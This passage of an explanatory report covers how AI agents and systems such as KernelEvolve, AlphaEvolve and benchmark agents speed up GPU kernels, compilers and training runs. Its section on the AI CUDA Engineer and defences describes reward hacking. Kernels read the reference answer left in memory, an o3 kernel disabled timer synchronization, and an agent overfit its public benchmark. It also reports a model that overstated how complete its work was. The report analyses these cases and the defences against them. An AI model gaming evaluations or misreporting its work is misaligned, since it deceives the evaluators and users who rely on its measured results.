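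The real headroom on the B200 is probably much smaller than 1.27×. When Stashuk and colleagues profiled their kernel, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all the idle time would make the kernel only about 4% faster at the same clock speed. The rest of the gap is probably due to a lower clock speed. The advertised peak assumes 1.85 GHz, but if the matrix units were equally busy during the speed test, the chip was running at about 1.5 GHz. Chips slow down to stay within their power limit, and a better kernel can reduce that slowdown only by using less energy per operation.

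Lower precision can raise the hardware limit itself. With 8-bit numbers, FlashAttention-3 reached almost 1,200 trillion operations per second on the H100, about 1.6 times its 16-bit speed. But its typical error on difficult inputs was almost 50 times as large, so using 8-bit numbers trades accuracy for speed.

New chips also change which tricks are worth using. NVIDIA doubled the speed of exponentials in the B200's successor, the B300, and in the related GB300. On the GB300, Stashuk and colleagues' forward-pass gain almost disappeared, although the backward pass was still about 10% faster. Tuning has already started again for the next generation, Vera Rubin. Together AI's *To Infinity and Beyond* (September 2026) describes spending several days learning the chip's new instructions and writing matrix-multiplication kernels for it.

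### How busy the chips are in a whole training run

For whole training runs, engineers usually report model FLOPs utilization, which is the arithmetic that the model requires divided by what the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. In 2023, Dao measured up to 72% with FlashAttention-2 when training a model with 2.7 billion parameters on a single machine with eight A100s.

Even the 72% figure is somewhat high, because the usual formula counts attention between all pairs of tokens, while causal attention needs only about half of them. For a model with the dimensions of GPT-3's 2.7-billion-parameter version and texts of 8,000 tokens, attention makes up a third of the counted arithmetic, so counting only the necessary half of it lowers the figure to about 60%.

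At 60%, a perfect program would be 1.67 times as fast. But if large matrix multiplications can reach only 80–90% of peak, a more realistic limit is 1.33× to 1.5×. Several things take up the remaining time:

- Matrix multiplications themselves run below peak speed.
- Normalization, activation functions and updates to the weights do little arithmetic for each byte they move, so memory bandwidth limits them.
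- Chips exchange data with each other and sometimes have to wait for it.
- To save memory, a run may recompute intermediate results, and the formula doesn't count this as useful work.
- Large runs also lose time to hardware failures, restarts and waiting for the slowest chip.

The last three matter more as a run spreads over more chips, so a run on thousands of chips normally has lower utilization than Dao's eight chips. For instance, if communication left the chips idle for a fifth of the time, utilization would fall from 60% to 48%, and a faster attention kernel couldn't recover that time.

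Dao's measurements also show how much attention affects the speed of a whole training run. Replacing FlashAttention with FlashAttention-2 sped up training of the 2.7-billion-parameter model by 29% on texts of 8,000 tokens, but by only 8% on texts of 2,000. If the new kernel made attention exactly twice as fast, Amdahl's law implies that attention then took about 29% of training time on the longer texts and 8% on the shorter ones. Raising attention from 73% to 100% of peak would therefore have sped up these runs by only another 8% and 2%, respectively.

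## Language-model agents that write kernels and speed up codebases

To create FlashAttention, a person had to see that softmax could be computed one block at a time. A language model can propose this kind of change because it writes whole programs instead of choosing from a list of settings.

### Propose, test, profile, revise

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes the system Meta uses to write kernels for the models that rank advertisements and posts. It starts from a version written in PyTorch, the library most AI researchers use to build models, and then repeats these steps:

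1. It picks one or more of the kernels it has written so far. The simplest rule always takes the fastest. Other rules sometimes take a slower one that may lead somewhere better, much as STOKE accepted some steps backwards.
2. It assembles a prompt from the code, error messages, timings, notes on earlier attempts and documents about the chip.
3. A language model edits the code through a series of small actions, such as reading a file, replacing some lines or checking for errors. For one simple kernel, this took 20 actions.
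4. It compiles the new kernel and compares the output with PyTorch's. A kernel that crashes or gives wrong answers scores zero.
5. It times the correct kernels and runs profilers, which record where the time went. The score is PyTorch's running time divided by the new kernel's.
6. It stops when the budget runs out, progress stalls or the kernel is fast enough.

STOKE relied on partial credit to guide its search, so it would have worked very poorly if every wrong kernel had scored zero. A language model can manage without partial credit because the error message often shows what to fix. Profiling helps in the same way. An older autotuner received only a candidate's running time, such as 3 milliseconds, while a language model can use a profile showing that the chip spent most of that time waiting for memory, and try fusing two operations.

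People still supply knowledge about the hardware. The programming manual for MTIA, Meta's own AI chip, was not in the models' training data, so Meta's engineers had to put the chip's rules and some sample code into a library of documents that the system can search.

### Kernel speedups and their baselines

When Ouyang, Guo and colleagues introduced the Stanford benchmark in *KernelBench* (2025), the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the 250 tasks. *KernelEvolve* reports correct kernels for all 250, but the two results are not directly comparable because the earlier one required kernels to be fast as well as correct. *KernelEvolve* also reports correct kernels for all 160 standard PyTorch operations tested on each of three kinds of chip.

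On Meta's own workloads, the speedups over PyTorch ranged from 1.25× to 17×:

| Kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Normalization, backward pass, on Meta's own chip | 17× |
| Shortening lists of a user's past actions | 9.8× |
| One-dimensional convolution | 6.5× |
| Plain attention in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model | 4.6× |
| Combining features in a ranking model | 4.0× |
| Searching a sparse index | 1.25× |

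The largest gain came on a new chip for which few people have written kernels. The attention result also looks less surprising given the last ten years of hand optimization. If "plain attention" means a program that writes all its attention scores to main memory, the 4.6× speedup may be mostly a rediscovery of FlashAttention. Meta describes its generated kernels as competitive with expert handwritten ones. That is a more modest claim than 17×, and probably a better guide to what an AI laboratory would gain on its most important kernels.

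Much of the benefit to Meta is saved labour, as it was with ATLAS. An expert takes two to eight weeks to write and tune one kernel for one type of chip, and the system takes hours. At two weeks each, 480 kernels would take one engineer more than 18 years, though the real saving is smaller because PyTorch already had good versions of many of them for common chips. But Meta runs more than 1,500 ranking models on chips from three designers, and new generations of chips arrive every 12 to 18 months.

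Sometimes having a kernel at all matters more than its speed. Meta's ranking models need more than 200 operations to prepare their input data. If one of these has no kernel for the AI chip, a separate group of ordinary servers may have to prepare the data and send the results over the network. In one such arrangement, a typical request took 58 milliseconds: about 42 for the part handled by the AI chips, 4 for preparing the data and 12 for the extra network traffic. Moving the preparation onto the AI chip, even with a mediocre kernel, could save the 12 milliseconds of network traffic, while speeding up the preparation on the separate servers could save at most 4.

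*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model against a stronger baseline. Its system, TTT-Discover, continues to train an open-weight model on the single problem it is trying to solve, so that the model learns from its own attempts. One problem was TriMul, an operation used in programs that predict protein shapes, for which human kernel writers had already competed in a public contest. TTT-Discover's kernel was over 15% better than the best human entries, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It used techniques that a good human engineer would recognize. According to the contest's organizers, it fused the small operations around the matrix multiplications and used NVIDIA's library to run the multiplications at lower precision.

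Some newer benchmarks avoid weak baselines by scoring kernels against the hardware limit. NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), for example, calculates how fast each computation could run on the chip and measures how much of the gap between a baseline and that speed a kernel closes. Suppose the chip could run each of two tasks in 4 milliseconds at best. An agent cuts the first from 10 milliseconds to 5, a 2× speedup, and the second from 100 milliseconds to 20, a 5× speedup. The first kernel now runs at 80% of the maximum speed and the second at 20%, even though the second had the larger speedup.

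### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language-model agents that wrote kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its GPUs. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations and published thousands of the kernels.

Within about a day, outside programmers had run some of the kernels and found that the gains were not real. One measured a kernel that was supposed to be far faster than PyTorch's and found it three times slower. Others traced the problem to Sakana's evaluation code, which first ran PyTorch's version of the operation and left the correct answer in the GPU's memory. A kernel could then be given the same memory for its own output and leave it mostly untouched. The evaluation code would read the correct answer from that memory, and the measured time would be short because the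 kernel had done almost no work.

Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had timed its kernels in two ways and got very different results, which should have been a warning.

Sakana confirmed that its system had bypassed the correctness check in a number of cases and had exploited other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized, said it had made the evaluation stricter and promised to revise its paper. Its researchers later published *robust-kbench*, a benchmark designed to be harder to cheat.

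Kernels that fool the evaluator can arise by chance, without any intent to cheat. If an agent writes thousands of kernels and a handful have a bug that fools the evaluator, those few will have the best scores. The search then keeps them, and the agent writes more like them. Bansal and Aiken could catch such candidates with a proof, but nobody has an equally practical way to prove that an arbitrary GPU kernel is correct to within rounding error.

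Later cases were harder to attribute to chance. In June 2025, METR described a kernel written by OpenAI's o3 model that searched the running program's memory for the answer the scoring code had already computed, and returned it. The kernel also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU. A GPU works in the background, so without that command the timer measures the time taken to request the work instead of the time taken to do it.

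### Defences, and a task whose answer is always zero

Evaluators have since become harder to cheat. They can run the candidate before the reference, or in a separate process, so that the candidate can't find the reference's answer. They can also fill the output memory with junk first, change the sizes and values of the inputs, and keep the timer where the candidate can't modify it.

The hardware limit also provides a simple check on reported speedups. If a kernel has to read 1 GB and write 1 GB, an H100 needs at least 0.6 milliseconds to move the data, so a measured time of 0.01 milliseconds proves that the kernel didn't do the work or that the timer is wrong. The check would miss a false 1.5× speedup on slow code, though, because the measured time would still be above the minimum.

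Stricter testing can't fix a badly chosen task. One KernelBench task multiplies matrices, takes the largest number in each row, subtracts the row's average and applies an activation function. Taking the largest number leaves one number per row, which is its own average, so the subtraction always gives zero, and the activation function leaves zero unchanged. A kernel that ignores its input and writes zeros is therefore correct for every ordinary input and extremely fast, but useless.

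Timing errors can distort results even when no agent exploits them. In June 2026 Anthropic found that its test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model had been running on whichever type of processor was available. On a fixed type, the score of Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 34.8× to 50.7×, while that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 30.1× to 30.8×. The correction increased the newer model's lead from 16% to 65%. An error that large doesn't matter much when models improve by a factor of ten, but it would hide the improvements of one or two percent that remain in well-tuned code.

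### From kernels to codebases

In a large codebase, an agent first has to find what is slow. Benchmarks differ in how much of this work the agent has to do.

*AlgoTune* (Press and colleagues, 2025) contains roughly 150 tasks. Each is a single function, such as solving a set of equations, with a reference version that usually calls a standard library. The paper's agent achieved an average speedup of 1.72×, mostly by finding better libraries or compiling the Python code. It did not invent new algorithms. Even its 142× speedup on one task came from replacing plain Python with BLAS calls, an extreme case of the same method. If ten programs each take an hour and one becomes 142 times as fast, the mean of the ten speedups is 15×, but running them all takes only 10% less time.

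*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) takes 102 tasks from the history of ten codebases. An agent gets the code as it was before a developer made it faster, and a program to speed up. It succeeds if it achieves at least 95% of the developer's speedup without breaking anything. The leading agents of early 2025 succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks. GSO's maintainers have since added a detector for solutions that cheat. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) has 498 similar tasks and gives partial credit. Agents averaged less than 0.15 times the experts' speedup, which would be less than 1.5× where an expert achieved 10×. They often worked on the wrong function. Both results are more than a year old, and the models tested are far weaker than current ones.

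FormulaCode collects its tasks automatically. Many scientific Python libraries keep timing programs that developers run on each new version. Sehgal and colleagues searched the results for sudden drops in running time and found 451 changes that had made a library faster, 311 of them in pandas, a library for working with tables. The agent receives the old code, the timing program and the percentage by which the developers reduced the running time.

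All three benchmarks therefore guarantee that an improvement exists, because a person has already found one. FormulaCode also gives the agent the size of that improvement. An engineer looking for a faster way to train a model doesn't know whether one exists, and may spend a week on code that is already close to its limit. The human solution isn't an upper limit, though, and an agent might find a better one.

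The Astropy example from FormulaCode also shows that a timing score can reward the wrong change. Creating an angle object was sometimes 14 times slower than creating similar objects, partly because the library checked that each angle was valid. Skipping such checks made creating one 5 to 10 times as fast. The developers rejected that change because invalid angles would have gone unnoticed, and they settled for a smaller speedup. An agent tested only on valid angles would have scored higher with the rejected version.

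### A regex engine that was fast on its benchmark

*There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, by Luu, describes an agent that worked for a month on a program that searches text for patterns called regular expressions. The program did well on the public benchmark the agent could use to measure its progress, but on tests Luu had held back, it was more than ten times slower than the best existing programs. Telling the agent not to specialize too much hadn't prevented this. After Luu told it that it was doing badly on hidden tests, the agent made more general improvements and roughly caught up with the second tier of existing programs.

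Luu then had an agent combine this program with ripgrep, a popular and very fast search tool. The new version starts searching with ripgrep's usual method while it translates the pattern into machine code, then switches to that code when it is ready. On long searches with a few very simple patterns, it was 2 to 4 times as fast as ripgrep. On representative searches from Luu's own records, which the agent hadn't used for tuning, it was about 7% faster. A separate attempt to tune the program for Luu's typical searches had gained 2% over ripgrep after one round and was still improving.

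The 7% figure fits the history of optimization better than the 2–4×. Superoptimizers also made selected fragments several times as fast and complete programs a few percent faster. Luu stressed, however, that these were quick experiments with little checking, and that indexing the files on the machine would be a more obvious way to speed up repeated searches. An index avoids most of the reading that the agent was trying to speed up.

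But each of these experiments took Luu only a few minutes. When a 2% gain needed days of an expert's time to implement and verify, most companies ignored it. Luu estimates that the cost has fallen about a thousandfold in some cases, which makes many more small gains worth pursuing. Twenty independent improvements of 2% each would together make a program 1.49 times as fast. But cheaper labour can't increase the number of such improvements that remain in an AI laboratory's code.

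Agents are also good at finding many improvements quickly. Luu mentions that Jamie Brandon, a performance engineer, tried an optimization exercise Anthropic had once used in hiring, then let Claude continue from the same point. Claude got a much better result. Brandon had already thought of many of its changes but hadn't got to them yet, and would have tried some of the others only after weeks on the problem.

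### Agent results in hours of human work

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), from METR, was an early attempt to compare agents and people on the same research-engineering tasks with the same amount of time. Its seven tasks included writing a fast kernel and speeding up a training script without changing its result. More than 60 human experts worked on them in eight-hour sessions.

With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as a person, which helped most at the beginning, but they gained less from additional time than the experts did. One agent wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts. These were models from 2024,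 and their successors can work productively for much longer.

Anthropic used a similar comparison in its system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. One test asks the model to speed up a kernel, and another is the small-model training task that had the timing error. Anthropic gave these results in June 2026:

| Model | Best kernel speedup | Average training speedup |
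|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 372× | 50.7× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399× | 60.8× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 431× | 69.6× |

About a year earlier, Claude Opus 4, tested the same way, had sped up the training task by only 3.95×. Anthropic counts a training speedup above 4× as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work.

Anthropic equates a 4× speedup of the kernel with one hour of human work, 200× with eight hours and 300× with forty. On this scale, going from one hour of work to eight makes the kernel 50 times as fast, but going from eight to forty makes it only 1.5 times as fast again. Mythos 5's kernel is 1.44 times as fast as the one that Anthropic equates with forty hours of work.

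A speedup of 431× also requires a slow starting point. Unless the new kernel does less arithmetic or moves less data, the original ran at no more than 0.23% of the hardware limit. The exercise measures skill at optimizing, but a laboratory's well-tuned kernels, such as those for attention, have far less room for improvement.

A model's score also depends on how long it keeps working. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 32.6× on the training task, well below the older Opus 4.7, because it usually stopped after one round of further improvements. Its best attempts came close to the older model's best.

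### What the models of late 2026 do

By September 2026 Anthropic had stopped running these tests because its recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, its researchers instead looked at how the model did in their own work. They found that it often presented guesses as facts and exaggerated how complete its work was. Those are good reasons to rely on the evaluator's measurement of a speedup and never on the agent's own report.

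METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found it especially strong on tasks with a clear numerical score and plenty of feedback. It did remarkably well on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget, although METR thought Anthropic might have trained it specifically for similar tasks. It was still below expert level on open-ended research and on judging conceptual arguments. METR suspects that much of AI research is more like these tasks than the speedrun, because feedback is rarer and takes more resources to get, and researchers often have to create their own measures of progress.

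According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in its "High" category for AI self-improvement and the related GPT-6.2 Sol below that category. These classifications can't be converted into speedups, so they don't show how the two models compare with Anthropic's at optimizing code.

The same month, METR (2026) published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it considered a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR again relied mainly on the budget speedrun, along with information from Anthropic. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

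## AlphaEvolve in Google's computing systems

Most results for language-model agents come from benchmarks, where nobody depends on the optimized program. Google has used programs found by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to train its Gemini models and run its data centres. For one kernel, it has published both the speedup and the effect on the whole training run.

### How AlphaEvolve works

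AlphaEvolve keeps a pool of programs and uses language models to improve them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe these steps:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The first program can be very crude.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from the pool to improve, and a few others as inspiration.
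3. It puts these into a prompt along with their scores and any background the engineer has provided, such as equations or research papers.
4. A language model proposes edits, each consisting of a piece of the existing code and its replacement. In 2025 AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many candidates quickly and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
5. The evaluator scores the new program. It can start with easy tests, so that bad candidates never reach the expensive ones.
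6. The new program joins the pool with its scores, and the process repeats.

Like KernelEvolve, AlphaEvolve sometimes builds on a program other than the best one so far. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, a 2026 paper on encrypted computing, explains that AlphaEvolve's methods for choosing programs balance a program's score against variety in features such as length and complexity.

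AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language model, whereas FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions. AlphaEvolve can therefore use around 100 compute-hours to test each candidate. At that rate, testing 2,000 candidates would take 200,000 compute-hours.

### A 23% faster kernel and 1% less training time

The Gemini result concerns a kernel that multiplies matrices on TPUs, Google's AI chips. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that chooses tile sizes for matrices of a given shape, without changing the arithmetic. It timed candidate rules on real TPUs, using half of the shapes Google had collected from the kernel's users. The other half tested whether the rule worked on shapes the search hadn't seen.

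The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' existing rule did, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve found this formula by search, whereas experts had derived the formulas that could replace ATLAS's search. Unlike an autotuner, AlphaEvolve doesn't have to run again whenever the shape of a matrix changes.

The two percentages imply how much of the training time the kernel took. If 23% faster means a 1.23× speedup, the kernel now takes 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its former time. It therefore saves 18.7% of its share of training time, f:

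f × 0.187 = 0.01, so f = 5.3%

By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast version of the kernel would have saved only 5.3% of the training time. AlphaEvolve achieved about a fifth of that saving. Further work on this kernel could save at most 4.4% of the new, shorter training time.

If 23% instead means that the kernel takes 23% less time, its original share was 0.01 / 0.23 = 4.3%, which is the most an infinitely fast version could have saved. Novikov and colleagues call the result a "kernel speedup", which suggests the first reading, but rounding affects the estimate more than the choice of reading does. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the first reading gives a share between 2.7% and 8.0%. The 23% is also an average over many shapes, and the calculation assumes that this average reflects how often training uses each shape.

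A 1% reduction in Gemini's training time would shorten a 100-day run by one day. Since Gemini also powers AlphaEvolve, this is a case of AI speeding up its own training, but halving the training time would take 69 separate 1% improvements.

### The attention kernel and its baseline

AlphaEvolve also edited low-level code that XLA, Google's compiler for neural networks, had generated for attention on GPUs. The code contained a version of FlashAttention and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. For one model configuration that Google used for inference (running a trained model), AlphaEvolve made the FlashAttention kernel 32% faster and the surrounding steps 15% faster. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the kernel's speedup as "up to 32.5%".

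One objection is that Google's compiled version of FlashAttention was probably not the fastest available. Novikov and colleagues describe the code as already highly optimized, but they compare AlphaEvolve's version only with the unmodified code, not with NVIDIA's cuDNN or the newest handwritten FlashAttention. They also don't report what share of the GPU's peak speed either version reached.

A rough calculation supports the objection. The fastest attention kernels on recent NVIDIA chips reach 75–79% of peak. If AlphaEvolve's version reached no more than 79%, the original ran at no more than 79 / 1.32 = 60%. This estimate doesn't apply if memory bandwidth limited the kernel's speed, as it often does when a model generates text. But it fits the result from NVIDIA's own agent, which beat cuDNN by at most 3.5%.

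So the 32% speedup is weak evidence that the best attention kernels can still be made much faster. The speedup could still save Google money if the company was running the slower version. Google reported that it had deployed the new tile-size and scheduling rules, but described the attention work only as "enabling future savings".

The evaluator tested each edit on random inputs. Such tests can miss rare errors, as Bansal and Aiken found, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

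### Recovering 0.7% of Google's computing resources

Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, has to avoid stranding resources. If jobs use up all of a machine's memory while half its processors are idle, no other job can use those processors. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for scoring the machines that could take a new job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the processor capacity the job needs divided by the machine's free capacity, and m is the same ratio for memory. The last two terms favour machines where c and m are similar.

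Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 64 GB free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.125 and scores −4.9, so the formula ranks it lower. The job would leave 2 processors and 56 GB free on that second machine, and later jobs would probably use up the processors and strand much of the memory.

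The baseline was the rule Google already used in production. Google tested the new formula in a simulator on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then deployed it everywhere. It found that the formula recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. A mistake in the formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine, because Borg scores only machines that can run the job.

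The recovery that Google describes as continuous is a constant 0.7%, not an additional 0.7% each year. It is like having seven more machines for every 1,000. The figure covers everything Google runs, so only part of the recovered capacity is available for AI research.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers takes 48 multiplications, while two rounds of Strassen's method take 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found the scheme indirectly, by making a series of 15 edits to improve a program that searches for such schemes. Some edits added random noise to help the search explore, and others pushed the numbers in the scheme towards whole and half values so the result would be exact.

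The scheme saves 2% of the multiplications in a single 4 × 4 product. Like Strassen's method, it also works on blocks of larger matrices. For matrices of width 4,096, a program could apply it six times, which would leave (48/49)⁶, or 88%, of the multiplications in Strassen's method. But real programs stop dividing matrices into blocks well before they reach single numbers, so they would save less.

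In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) doubts that AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication scheme has much practical value. The scheme uses complex numbers even when both matrices contain only real ones, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. Davis calculates that it needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices, compared with 49 for Strassen's algorithm. None of Google's reported infrastructure savings came from this scheme.

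### Weeks of expert work reduced to days

AlphaEvolve also reduced the time needed to optimize the Gemini kernel. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, the time fell from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Novikov and colleagues write "several months" instead of weeks.

This labour saving is separate from the 1% saving in training time. Suppose experts would have needed eight weeks to find an equally good rule. Having the rule eight weeks earlier saves 1% of eight weeks of training, or about half a day of computing. The experts can also spend those eight weeks on other work, which is probably worth more to a laboratory that is short of kernel engineers.

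However, someone still has to build the evaluator, collect realistic inputs and check the result. Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, a software company and AlphaEvolve customer, describes a similar division of work in Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius's *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (2026): "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." Davis asked DeepMind to publish the human time, number of attempts and computing behind its results, including the failures. Without those figures, nobody outside Google can calculate the net saving.

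### What Google reported next

In December 2025 Google Cloud was still citing the same figures: 23%, 1% and 0.7%. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published in May, gives no new figure for Gemini's training time or for Borg. It reports mostly new targets:

- AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what to remove from a cache in two days, where earlier efforts had taken people months.
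- It reduced the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage for each request by 20%.
- It helped find compiler strategies that made software nearly 9% smaller.
- It became a regular tool for designing TPUs.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, but tools used later in Google's design process independently found the same improvement. The 2026 report describes a counterintuitive new circuit that went into the next generation of TPUs, but gives no figure for its savings.

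These reports don't show whether gains on the original targets grew or shrank. Google may have found little more to improve there, or may simply not have published it. Its compiler work is more informative because the papers compare AlphaEvolve with strong earlier optimizers:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Tested on | Baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlining, for size | More than ten Google programs | LLVM's handwritten rule | 8.79% smaller |
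| Inlining, for size | The same programs | Google's neural network | About 0.3% smaller |
| Inlining, for speed | Clang | LLVM's handwritten rule | 0.61% faster |
| Code layout | Clang | Best earlier layout method | 1.6% faster |
| Code layout | Google Search | Layout method in production | 0.23% faster |

The inlining results come from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), in which AlphaEvolve writes the inlining rule and a conventional autotuner sets the numbers in it. The rule made programs 8.79% smaller, which is probably the source of Google's "nearly 9%". But MLGO's neural network had already made the same programs 8.52% smaller. The new rule's main advantage is that it is ordinary C++ code, which engineers can read and maintain.

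Improving speed was harder. In slides from October 2025, the Magellan team reported only matching the handwritten rule and called AlphaEvolve's performance ceiling an open research question. In the later paper, a search with Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled at 2.4% slower than that rule. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, also starting from scratch, failed to beat the rule after about a week. It beat the rule by 0.61%, but only when the researchers started it from the older model's best program.

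*AI-PROPELLER* (Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaEvolve's work on code layout, which means placing pieces of machine code that run one after another close together in memory. Google's existing optimizer, Propeller, which mostly rearranged code within each function, had already sped up Clang by 7.3%. After 2.7 days of search, AlphaEvolve found a way to interleave pieces of different functions, which added 1.6%. Limiting it to rearrangements within functions gave only about 0.6%, so most of the gain came from the larger search space.

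The layout rule for Clang made no difference to Google Search. A separate optimization run for Google Search gained 0.23% over the method in production. To detect improvements this small, the team fixed the processor's clock speed and ran each candidate ten times, which kept the variation between runs to 0.02–0.04%.

AlphaEvolve's customers report much larger gains. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote the payments company Klarna saying it doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after testing nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks. But Google chose which customers to feature, and Klarna's search also changed the model's design, so the faster training run did a different computation from the original. Klarna's code may also have had more room for improvement than Google's compilers.

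Google's kernels may also still have considerable room for improvement. MaxKernel, a newer system of Google agents separate from AlphaEvolve, writes complete TPU kernels. The paper *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's kernels as matching those that experts tuned by hand. An updated version of the paper reports an average speedup of 2.32× over human-written versions of eight production kernels, according to *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026). That is far more than AlphaEvolve's 1.23×, but the kernels and baselines differ. If these kernels took 5.3% of training time, as the Gemini kernel apparently did, a 2.32× speedup would cut total training time by 3%.

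## The NanoGPT speedrun: human and agent effort on one objective

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model in the least time. Anyone can read the code behind each record, so researchers can compare what people and agents achieve on the same objective and how much effort each takes. The speedrun is better documented than AlphaEvolve, since Google's reports on AlphaEvolve leave out most of the failed attempts and human hours behind each success.

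### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

According to the contest description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, entrants use eight H100 chips to train a language model until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text kept out of training. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(p) over the sample, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of 3.8%, about as good as guessing among 27 equally likely tokens.

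The speedrun started from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The program took the equivalent of 45 minutes on the same hardware, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Entrants can change almost anything about the model and how it learns, so a new entry only has to match the old one's loss, not reproduce its model.

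| Date | Record | Speedup since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | – |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15× |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19× |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31× |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 33× |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68× |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403× |

Most of the roughly 100 records since 2024 were small improvements, many of them under 1%. Gains this small are easy to confuse with differences between machines, so the contest measures each change against a fresh run of the previous record. In one case the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the next entrant's machine took 86.74 seconds to run the same code and 86.22 seconds with the entrant's change. The maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the official record to get a new record of 85.58 seconds.

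The last two records in the table were much larger improvements. The first cut the time by 41% through a combination of changes, including a table with 84.6 million rows for short sequences of tokens. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) then cut the remaining time by 83%, more than all earlier records since January 2025 combined.

Brunborg used the machine's processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text. For a given sequence of tokens, the table lists the tokens that most often came next. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Some passages in the test sample, such as a line from *The Merchant of Venice*, occur only one to five times in those 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4–4.6, meaning it gives the correct token a probability of 1–3%. Hints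 raise this probability to 83–97%. Most of the total gain, however, came from more ordinary phrases.

This is a new way of reaching the target, and tuning the old program would never have found it. But a network that trains for under seven seconds has presumably learned much less by itself than one that trains for forty, so anyone who wanted the network without the table would gain less than the record suggests.

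### Where the first 31× came from

In April 2026 METR published a classification of the first 77 records, which 36 people had submitted by March. A researcher went through the code changes with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and judged how deep each idea was and where it came from. These are one person's judgements, but the examples make the categories fairly clear:

- Upgrading a software library or changing a single setting was shallow.
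- Increasing the amount of text per training step in three phases was moderate, because it took some expertise to adapt a known idea.
- Bigram hash embedding, which gives the model extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens, was deep.
- Only new research that others adopted widely counted as a breakthrough.

Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times as fast. Since successive speedups multiply, the deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One shallow change, lowering the limit on the model's output scores from 30 to 15, cut the time by 4.8%. That was more than the 3.1% cut from a deep one, paired-head attention, which is a new kind of attention invented for the speedrun.

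The ideas' origins show a similar pattern:

| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6× | 14% |

The contest began with an old training program, and early entrants mostly brought it up to date. One record, for example, got a 30% speedup by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released tool for writing attention kernels. Its developers had done the difficult part. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

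So most of the 31× speedup reflects how far the starting program lagged behind published research. A laboratory whose training code is already up to date could not gain the imported 6.7× again.

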